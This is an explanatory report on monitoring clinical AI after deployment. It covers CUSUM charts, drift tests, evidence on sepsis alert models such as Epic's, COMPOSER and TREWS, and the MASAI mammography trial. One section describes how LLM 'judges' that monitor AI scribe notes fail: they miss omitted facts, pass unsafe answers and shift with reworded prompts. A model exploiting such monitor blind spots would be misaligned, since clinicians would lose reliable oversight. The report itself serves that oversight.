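The monthly chart ignores every earlier month. Five months in a row at 30% are strong evidence of a decline, yet none of them crosses the line. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds the shortfalls together. The invented hospital expects 70 correct alerts a month and wants to detect a fall to 60, so it takes the midpoint, 65, as its reference:

new total = previous total + 65 − this month's correct alerts

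The hospital resets the total to zero whenever it drops below zero, so that a long period of good performance cannot hide a later decline. The hospital raises an alarm when the total reaches 23. The table shows the first five months after a fall to 30%.

| Month | Correct alerts out of 200 | PPV | Added to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 31% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 58 | 29% | 7 | 10 |
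| 3 | 66 | 33% | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 57 | 28.5% | 8 | 17 |
| 5 | 59 | 29.5% | 6 | 23 |

The alarm comes in month 5, although no single month was near the monthly chart's limit of 25%. On average, this chart takes roughly five months to detect a fall of this size and the monthly chart takes 17, with similar rates of false alarms. If the PPV were still 35%, the total would lose five points in an average month and stay close to zero. When the number of alerts varies, the hospital can use 32.5% of each month's alerts as the reference.

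Statisticians developed risk-adjusted versions of these charts to compare deaths among each surgeon's patients with the number expected for those patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) also cites a related sequential test. Researchers applied it retrospectively to the deaths of children after heart surgery at Bristol and to deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered many of them.

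The cause is not clear from an alarm alone. PPV also falls when nurses and doctors get better at preventing the deteriorations that the model predicts, so the baseline should come from live use and not from the original test. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) proposes weighting patients to correct for treatment. Before this monitoring can start, the hospital must run the tool for a while solely to learn which patients doctors treat in response to its predictions, and it would need some simpler safeguard during that period.

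CUSUM charts can also monitor models that update themselves as data arrive. Methods for continuous updating mostly guarantee good average performance over a long period, so performance can still drop suddenly within it. Feng and colleagues designed chart limits that adjust as the model and the clinicians change, to control the false alarm rate.

### What false alarms cost

A single chart with limits at three standard deviations gives a false alarm every 60 years, but a hospital with 40 tools and ten measures for each has 400 charts and would get about six a year. With limits at two standard deviations, it would get about nine a month, and each would take somebody hours to investigate. Data scientists who repeatedly find nothing wrong may start to check alarms less carefully, just as nurses do with false alerts.

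False alarms can also lead a hospital to change a model that was working. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUROC was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. If a team had retrained the tool after the worst period, it might have been reacting to chance variation.

The right balance between late alarms and false alarms depends on the tool. Patients could die if an alarm about a sepsis model comes late, so frequent false alarms may be worth it. For a model that predicts missed appointments, the hospital can wait for stronger evidence.

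### Monitoring as hypothesis testing

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals mostly check their models by hand, sporadically, and only react once clinicians notice something wrong. They propose a sequence of formal statistical tests with stated error rates. The first set compares patients before and after deployment to see whether the inputs, or their relationship to the outcome, have changed. If they have, a further test asks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin τ that the hospital chose in advance as clinically important. With M₀ for performance before deployment and M₁ for performance now, the two hypotheses are:

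H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

Alternatively, the hospital can set a fixed minimum and test whether performance has dropped below it. Suppose the invented hospital sets the minimum PPV at 30%. A month at 26% would not be enough to conclude that the model has fallen below it, because chance alone would produce a figure that low about one time in nine if the true PPV were exactly 30%. If the true PPV were 25%, the hospital would need about 500 alerts with known outcomes, two and a half months' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

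Dolin and colleagues suggest that the test can demonstrate sustained performance, but it starts by assuming that the model is fine, and a hospital with few labelled patients will rarely have enough data to reject that assumption. Failing to find a decline is therefore weak reassurance. A hospital that wants evidence of safety should instead start by assuming that PPV is 30% or lower and look for enough evidence to reject that. This takes about 530 alerts if the true PPV is 35%.

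To reduce the labelling, clinicians could review only the patients whose cases would be most informative for the test, often those for whom the model is least certain. The error rate among these patients would overstate the model's overall error rate, but Dolin and colleagues cite methods that select cases this way and keep the test valid. They also propose testing whether errors have become concentrated in particular kinds of patient, which overall PPV can miss. For example, if men and women each receive half the alerts, and PPV rises from 35% to 40% for men and falls from 35% to 30% for women, overall PPV stays at 35%.

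If the inputs don't change, monthly tests for a change at the usual 5% significance level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Dolin and colleagues point to sequential methods that allow for this repeated testing. They also assume that patients within each period are independent of one another, which is doubtful during an outbreak or when the same people keep returning. Their approach is better than a CUSUM chart for specifying what size of decline matters, and a hospital could use the chart to notice a change and the test to decide whether it is large enough to act on.

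### Tools that write text

Dolin and colleagues do not cover LLMs, whose notes and advice have no recorded outcome to check against. Clinicians can read a sample of this output, but Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million visits a week. Companies and hospitals therefore use a second model, called an AI judge, to grade the first model's output against written criteria, such as whether a note lists the right medicines.

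AI judges predictably miss certain kinds of error. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a test of eight judge designs. The judges detected added or altered content well, but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In an evaluation of decision support for children's care, judges that had to give a pass or fail verdict passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. High overall agreement with clinicians can hide these failures. If 2% of notes omit an emergency instruction and the judge passes every note, it agrees with clinicians 98% of the time but catches none of the dangerous notes.

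The judge can also change. Vendors update the underlying models, sometimes without notice, and small changes in the judge's instructions can have large effects. In an audit of three commercial AI scribes, rewording only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A score could therefore fall because the scribe got worse or because the judge became stricter.

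To check for this, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled. Nothing that happens to the product can affect those cases, so if their scores change, the judge has changed. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how even an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people because the cases it sees are new, perhaps after a clinic opens a service that the judge's criteria don't cover. The fixed set cannot detect that, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians also review new cases.

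Suppose a judge passed 95% of a scribe's notes in January, and clinicians and the fixed set gave the same figure. If the judge passes only 88% of new notes by June, checking against clinicians and the fixed set helps narrow down the cause.

| Judge's pass rate on the fixed notes in June | Clinicians' pass rate on new notes in June | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | The scribe is worse, or visits are harder to document |
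| 88% | 95% | The judge has become stricter |
| 95% | 95% | The judge is wrongly failing a new kind of note |

The opposite pattern, in which clinicians find more notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay level, is more dangerous because only the clinicians' review would reveal it. They should therefore read a random sample that includes notes the judge passed, without seeing its verdict. The sample also needs to be large enough to catch uncommon errors. If 2% of notes contain a serious omission, a monthly review of 100 notes has a 13% chance of finding none. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest running a CUSUM chart on how often clinicians and the judge disagree, which would combine evidence from small samples over time, but nobody has yet shown how well this works in a hospital.

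Reviewers recommend treating an LLM judge like any other clinical model. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) advises hospitals to lock the judge's version, repeat the full validation before any update and recalibrate it periodically, perhaps every quarter, as clinical guidelines change. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) also recommends audit logs and a period in silent mode. Current practice falls short of this advice. Of 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, 13 had no validation by human experts, and the rest had a median of three experts.

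Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues propose that the developer track drift and system stability while the hospital checks whether the tool is safe in its own workflow. They think complaints and reports of serious harm are unlikely to be enough on their own. A patient whose note omitted a warning may never learn that it was missing. Dividing the work this way also depends on sharing data, because a hospital that cannot see the developer's update log will struggle to explain a sudden change in its notes. A health system can start small. *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a first set of feasible measures of safety, equity and effects on workflow, which the university piloted on its AI scribe.

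### How much follow-up happens

A review of gaps in reporting found a surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools. Some manufacturers may have plans that they do not publish, and those with plans may not carry them out.

Published research has the same gap. Saleem and colleagues found only two emergency department studies that looked at a tool after implementation, and they list weak plans for monitoring drift among the persistent barriers. Their search ended in February 2025, so it misses most work on LLMs.

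Hospitals monitor AI tools more than the literature suggests, but much of that monitoring is basic. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals, 58.1% of which did some monitoring after implementation in 2024. Most of the hospitals that monitored did not check continuously for drift, and 47.4% of all hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) concludes that most deployed radiology AI lacks robust monitoring, although radiology has the largest share of FDA-approved tools.

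*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports interviews that may help explain these percentages. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic centre recalled that the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and had then settled on one check a year as better than none. If the invented hospital checked its model once a year, a fault could go unnoticed through 2,400 alerts.

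Money is the main obstacle. According to IHI, most health systems lack the staff and funding to monitor their models comprehensively. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, who helped develop its framework, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. A small hospital pays almost as much as a large one to monitor a given model, because it needs the same charts and expertise. It also has fewer alerts, so its charts take longer to show the same decline.

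### What the law requires

As of December 2026, FDA regulates AI tools in the United States that count as medical devices, and the duties it imposes fall mainly on manufacturers. They must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but no general rule requires them to publish a tool's accuracy each year. A manufacturer that includes a predetermined change control plan when it seeks authorisation can later make the planned changes without a new application. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that FDA's guidance on these plans calls for justified reference standards and for test data kept separate from development. The guidance sets no thresholds for AI judges.

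In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), FDA asked for views by 1 December 2025 on how manufacturers and hospitals measure real-world performance, what should trigger a closer look, and how users' behaviour changes results over time. FDA noted that retrospective tests and static benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. FDA's 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, extended these questions to tools such as LLMs, with comments due by 19 October 2026. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the discussion paper, some on monitoring after a product goes on sale. Neither FDA document is guidance or draft guidance, and neither changes what manufacturers must do.

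EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to run a surveillance system for every device on the market. The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI-enabled medical devices. Article 72 will require providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Hospitals that use these systems will have to monitor them according to the providers' instructions and report serious incidents.

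These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, so the final list of duties may be shorter. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests that monitoring under Article 72 should track how often doctors override the tool and whether staff use it outside its intended purpose. It also advises writing the division of work between manufacturer and hospital into the purchase contract.

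The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain. Post-market surveillance regulations that came into force there on 16 June 2025 cover medical devices in general, including software. Manufacturers must keep a surveillance plan, collect data on devices in use and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. A gradual fall in PPV might never produce a reportable incident, so it would be detected only if the manufacturer's plan included measuring accuracy.

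## Follow-up of hospital early-warning models

The Epic Sepsis Model spread to hundreds of US hospitals before outside researchers had published a test of it. Epic Systems, which held 41.3% of the US inpatient market for electronic patient records in 2025, supplies the model to hospitals that use its software. The model scores each adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers a staff alert.

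### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, searched for independent tests of Epic's models, and the earliest they found for sepsis dates from 2021. In that test, researchers at the University of Michigan checked the scores of 38,455 admissions and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of admissions, or about 2,540 cases, so staff would have received about 7,000 alerts to find roughly 840 of them.

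Other researchers then tested version 1 at nine hospitals in one network and found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. A further Michigan study found 0.62. Patel and colleagues pooled all three studies, which covered 922,754 admissions, and got 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70), with the whole interval below the lowest figure Epic gave.

One reason for the gap is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection, so the score could rise because of the doctor's suspicion and still count as a successful prediction. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall. This fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures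 appear to be AUROCs written as percentages, in which case 53% is barely better than guessing. The commentary also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023.

### Version 2 at four health systems

In 2022 Epic released version 2, which uses boosted decision trees and which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Epic's own tests gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting the day each one switched to version 2. All four had tuned the model first. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

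| Health system | Period studied | AUROC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4 months | 0.82 | 13% | 14 | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 17 months | 0.85 | 26% | 29 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 2 months | 0.90 | 25% | 37 | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 12 months | 0.92 | 20% | 35 | 21 |

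The last column counts every score above the threshold, including repeats. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

The four health systems stopped sending alerts from version 1 but kept it running, so Wong and colleagues could compare both versions on the same patients. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold.

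The results varied partly because sepsis began at different points in the hospital stay. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, where patients often arrive with a developing infection. At Michigan and Oregon, more than half began later in the stay, among sicker patients whose abnormal results have many possible causes. The same score also means different things at different sites. A hospital like Michigan, which needed a threshold of 14, would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37.

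The 60% figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour with no blood count available. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores in that situation. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the share that the model caught from 60% to 42%. Missing them may matter less than this drop suggests, because the study's definition of sepsis requires cultures and antibiotics, so doctors had usually begun to act on these patients anyway.

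Doctors may also have ordered more cultures and antibiotics because of the alerts, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with sepsis stayed at its historical level after the switch, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

The study gave one accuracy figure per site, so even Oregon's 17 months of data can't show whether the model got worse over time. It also did not measure deaths. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, nearly three years after version 2 came out.

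### What counts as sepsis, and what counts as a prediction

No single test can confirm sepsis, so researchers identify it from patterns in patient records, and a model's score depends on which pattern they choose. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 in silent mode at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts from March to August 2024 and scored the same predictions for 198,494 visits against three definitions of sepsis.

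| Definition | Used mainly for | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to Medicare | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The sepsis definition with the best AUROC did not give the most useful alerts. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, about 11% of flagged patients met the Sepsis-3 definition and about 7% met SEP-1, which fewer patients meet overall.

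The choice of patients mattered even more than the definition. Emergency patients who went home without being admitted made up 68% of the visits, and most of them were easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Ward nurses look after these admitted patients, so the lower figure better indicates how well the model would rank their patients. Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUROC week by week and found no drift, though less than six months is a short time to look for it.

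Researchers must also decide whether to count patients or predictions. If a model updates its score every 15 minutes and a patient without sepsis stays above the threshold for ten hours, that is one false alarm in a patient-level analysis and 40 in a prediction-level analysis.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated version 2 of a sepsis model both by patient and by prediction. They ran it in silent mode, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. By patient, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. By prediction, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. When the researchers simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alerts had silenced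 later ones closer to the onset of sepsis.

The prediction-level figure is lower than the 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found when they counted predictions over the next 12 hours. Local tuning probably explains part of the difference, but the method may explain more. Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Most sepsis at these hospitals began within 12 hours of arrival, so a model can do fairly well across a whole stay by giving new arrivals higher scores, but ranking patients at the same hour after admission is harder.

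Patient-level analysis also depends on how long each patient stays, because a longer stay gives the score more chances to reach a high value. At the Boston hospitals, the median stay without sepsis was 4.7 hours, so these patients had few chances to trigger a false alarm and the model looked better. In intensive care, the bias can make a model look worse. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues tested a different model on 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. The AUROC was lower when they used each patient's highest score than when they counted every prediction, but the two were about the same once they matched the observation times of patients with and without sepsis.

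Counting patients is reasonable when a team uses the model once per patient to build a watch list, but when nurses receive each alert as it happens, the prediction-level figures are much closer to what they experience.

### COMPOSER: deaths before and after

Accuracy figures can't show whether a model reduces deaths. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this for COMPOSER, a neural network developed at the University of California San Diego. Nurses in the university's two emergency departments began receiving its alerts in December 2022. The team compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the alerts began with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

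In the later period, 9.5% of the patients died in hospital. The team used the earlier data to forecast that 11.4% would have died without the alerts, allowing for trends, seasons and how ill the patients were. They therefore estimated that the alerts lowered mortality by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 deaths in five months.

This estimate depends heavily on the forecast. The recorded death rate fell only 0.8 points from 10.3% in the earlier period, and chance could easily explain a fall of that size. The other 1.1 points of the estimated benefit come from a predicted rise that did not happen. Some rise was plausible, since the later period ran from December to April and respiratory infections are common in winter. But the patients' ages, other illnesses and organ-failure scores were almost the same in both periods, and the earlier period included two pandemic winters,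 which are a poor guide to an ordinary winter.

Both departments received the alerts, so the study had no comparison group from the same months to show whether something else had lowered the death rate. The team knew of no other improvement project at the time. Deaths fell significantly at the hospital that serves many poorer patients but not at the specialist referral hospital.

An alert can also change who counts as having sepsis. The definition requires cultures and antibiotics, so if alerts lead doctors to order these for milder cases, the death rate falls even if no lives are saved. The departments recorded 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before the alerts and 7.9 a day afterwards, about 110 more than expected over the 145 days. If 2% of those extra patients died and the death rate for everyone else stayed at 10.3%, the overall rate would be 9.5%, the rate the hospitals recorded. The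 similar organ-failure scores count against this explanation, but they are too coarse to exclude it.

The process measures support a real effect. Doctors completed the recommended set of early sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. Nurses closed only about 6% of alerts without responding, and this share did not change over the five months. Andre Holder, a physician and researcher who was not involved in the study, told Fortune (*1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis*, 2024) that he had no major concerns about the methods. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that a new alert may work partly by drawing attention to sepsis and that longer follow-up is needed.

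By then the hospitals had begun to change the tool. Since May 2024, an LLM has read the patient's notes whenever COMPOSER's score is in an uncertain middle range, and the system sends an alert only if the notes also point to sepsis. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) tested this version on 754 patients in its first six weeks. It found that 58% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 25% for COMPOSER alone, and that both versions caught 71% of sepsis cases.

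That study measured accuracy but not deaths, so the mortality result covers only the first five of the about 17 months that the hospitals used the earlier version. The new version may well have kept the benefit, since it catches as many cases and interrupts nurses less. But it may not catch the same patients, because it can flag some whose scores were too low for the earlier version and drop others whose notes do not suggest sepsis.

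### TREWS: prompt and late responses

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a longer record. It ran for two years at five hospitals and produced 31,591 alerts from 469,419 hospital visits. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an assessment for 89% of the alerts, a much higher response rate than the 13% the commentary reported for Epic's model. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed.

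The researchers' 2022 study of deaths compared patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the first group was 18% less likely to die in hospital.

This design avoids the main problem of a before-and-after study because both groups were in hospital during the same months. However, clinicians decided which group each patient joined. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have sepsis and an alert. Of these, 600 have typical symptoms and 400 have vague ones that are harder to recognise. Suppose 10% of the patients with typical symptoms and 20% of those with vague symptoms die, however quickly staff respond.

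| | Typical symptoms | Vague symptoms | All patients | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 480 (48 die) | 160 (32 die) | 640 (80 die) | 12.5% |
| Confirmed later or never | 120 (12 die) | 240 (48 die) | 360 (60 die) | 16.7% |

In this example, patients with a prompt confirmation are 25% less likely to die, even though promptness makes no difference. Adjustment removes the part of this bias that comes from recorded facts, such as blood pressure and lactate, but not the part that comes from things nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks or how busy the ward is. The bias could also hide a benefit if staff responded fastest to the patients who looked closest to death, because the prompt group would then seem to do worse.

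Patients in both groups had the alert, so the TREWS study compared prompt responses with late ones, not hospitals that had TREWS with hospitals that didn't. A doctor who confirms an alert within an hour might have noticed the sepsis soon anyway. Even if the estimated 18% fall in sepsis deaths is right, a hospital that installs TREWS should not expect a fall that large, because some of its patients would have had prompt treatment without it.

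Bayesian Health, a company that grew out of this research, now sells the system. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced in September that it would extend the software to more of its hospitals, citing the 2022 mortality figure. An executive at the California health system MemorialCare told MedCity News (2026) that mortality was 3.6 percentage points lower when clinicians engaged with the alerts. This is the same kind of comparison as the one in 2022, with the same weakness.

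The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's software in May 2026, and the company described it as the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance. The company says the FDA had not historically overseen such monitors, which would explain how Epic's model spread so widely without a regulator reviewing its accuracy. In the announcement, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* (Health IT Outcomes), a company executive said few firms had done the work of "measuring outcomes long enough to know it's still working". The mortality figure in the same announcement came from the 2022 study. In September 2026, Medicare approved an extra payment to hospitals that use the software, according to Bayesian Health (2026).

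TREWS has spread from five hospitals to large health systems on the evidence of one study of deaths. The figures its users have reported since then do not include a comparison with similar hospitals that lack it. Each new group of hospitals that installs TREWS could be used to make that comparison, and a health system that plans to install it everywhere could do so as a stepped-wedge trial.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

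Few trials have assigned sepsis alerts at random, and most were small. Boussina and colleagues describe one with 142 patients, in which those with a machine-learning alert had lower mortality and shorter stays. They also describe a randomised project at a single hospital that used version 1 of Epic's model. Patients in the alert group spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days, even though other hospitals had found the model's accuracy poor. An imprecise alert may still help if staff can check it quickly, or if it reminds them to think of sepsis.

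*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of 11 studies, found only three that measured anything beyond diagnostic accuracy. These were the COMPOSER and TREWS studies and a Thai trial in which 68% of patients with sepsis in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the group without alerts. Time to antibiotics is a surrogate outcome, although doctors have better reasons to trust it than most surrogates.

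A trial large enough to detect a reduction in deaths would take years at one hospital. The formula from the Penda trial gives about 4,100 patients with sepsis per group to detect a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%, the effect that Boussina and colleagues estimated. Their two emergency departments see roughly 2,700 such patients a year, so a trial there would take about three years, and longer if it randomised departments or shifts instead of patients.

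*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (risk ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.71 to 0.91). The narrow interval accounts only for chance. Pooling does not correct bias in the individual studies, so if many of the improvements they measured would have happened without alerts, the pooled figure overstates the benefit.

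### Models that warn of any deterioration

Epic's Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or need intensive care, has held up better than its sepsis model in outside tests. Patel and colleagues pooled seven studies with 542,983 admissions and found an AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. Michigan researchers measured 0.80 in a study published in 2021 and 0.83 in another published in 2023. This suggests that the index's performance did not decline quickly there, although the two studies covered different patients.

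Even so, its accuracy varied from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Raising the alert threshold from a score of 41 to 54 would have increased the share of correct alerts from 6% to 14%, but reduced the share of deteriorations caught from half to a quarter. These studies measured accuracy, so they don't show whether patients did better.

CHARTWatch alerts staff on the general medicine ward of St Michael's Hospital in Toronto. In 2024, Amol Verma and colleagues published an evaluation comparing 19 months with the system, from November 2020 to June 2022, with a period of more than three years before it. Deaths, excluding patients in palliative care, fell from 2.1% to 1.6% of admissions (adjusted relative risk 0.74, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.00).

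The team also followed the hospital's heart, lung and kidney wards, which did not have the alerts. Deaths there fell too, from 2.1% to 1.9%, though that change could be due to chance. After the researchers subtracted this change, the benefit on the general medicine ward was no longer statistically significant. The comparison wards make the design stronger than COMPOSER's, but they also make the benefit look less certain. The pandemic complicates the comparison because it began just before the end of the earlier period and changed which patients went to which ward. The published results end in June 2022, so they don't show whether staff still respond to the alerts as they did then.

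The strongest evidence that a deterioration model can save lives comes from a cluster-randomised trial of CONCERN, published by Sarah Rossetti and colleagues in 2025. CONCERN uses patterns in nurses' documentation, on the principle that a worried nurse checks on a patient and writes notes more often than the rules require. The researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems to have the warnings or not, and followed 60,893 hospital stays over a year. On units with the warnings, the risk of death at any given moment was about 36% lower and stays were about 11% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common, as expected if staff were acting sooner.

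An effect this large is surprising for a tool that only passes on nurses' own concern, which alone would make a second trial valuable. The result is also an average over one year, so it doesn't show whether the benefit faded as staff got used to the warnings.

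## Follow-up of AI in cancer screening

Interval cancers can take years to be detected, so the benefits of a screening tool appear slowly and in stages. MASAI, the Swedish trial of the Transpara mammogram software, is the best example. It randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and its researchers have published three sets of results.

| Published | Women analysed | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
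|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 80,020 | Readings of mammograms | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| February 2025 | 105,915 | Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| January 2026 | 105,915 | Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

### How the software divided the work

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 to 24 months, and two radiologists normally read each one. In the AI group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they could see the software's marks around suspicious areas only after looking at the images themselves.

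The software also flagged the women it rated in about the top 1% for risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled 38.9% of them. Being able to overrule the software probably helped radiologists keep false alarms down.

Only about 7% of mammograms in the AI group scored 10, so the workload fell immediately. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported 44.3% fewer readings, though they counted readings rather than hours. The protocol required more than 3 cancers detected per 1,000 women for the trial to continue, a low bar. At this stage, radiologists had found 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

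### More cancers, and the risk of overdiagnosis

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that, with all the women included, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase (95% interval 9% to 51%). False alarms hardly changed, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

The gain had been 20% in the first report, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that it grew because the radiologists were learning to work with the software. If both reports counted the early participants in the same way, screening the last 25,900 women found 94 cancers with AI and 59 without it, a gain of 57%. Learning could explain this increase, but the numbers are small enough that chance could too.

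Finding more breast cancers helps women only if those cancers would have harmed them. Some grow so slowly that the woman would never have noticed them, and finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. An overdiagnosed woman may have surgery and radiotherapy for no benefit, and her doctors cannot tell that she did not need them. Overdiagnosis is most likely with low-grade tumours and in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules where they began.

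| Type of cancer found at screening | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| In situ, low grade | 3 | 3 |
| In situ, intermediate grade | 29 | 20 |
| In situ, high grade | 32 | 20 |
| Invasive, grade 1 (slowest-growing) | 100 | 67 |
| Invasive, grade 2 | 128 | 118 |
| Invasive, grade 3 | 35 | 29 |

The table leaves out 16 cancers without a published grade. Hernström and colleagues stress that low-grade in situ cancers did not increase. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, cancer prevention specialists interpret the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit and not of overdiagnosis. That is too confident, because the largest increase was in grade 1 invasive cancers, which made up 33 of the 76 extra and are the invasive cancers most likely to be harmless. But radiologists also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with AI and 6 without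 it. The mix of tumours therefore cannot show whether the extra cancers reflect real benefit or overdiagnosis.

### What the interval cancers showed

The number of interval cancers is a better test than the number of cancers found at screening. If the software helps a radiologist find a tumour that would have become a lump within two years, screening finds one more cancer and there is one fewer interval cancer. Finding an overdiagnosed cancer also adds to the number found at screening, but it doesn't reduce the number of interval cancers, because that cancer would never have become a lump.

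*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 women) and 1.76 without it (93 women). The ratio is 0.88, widely quoted as "12% fewer", but its 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect might be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* (The ASCO Post) gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

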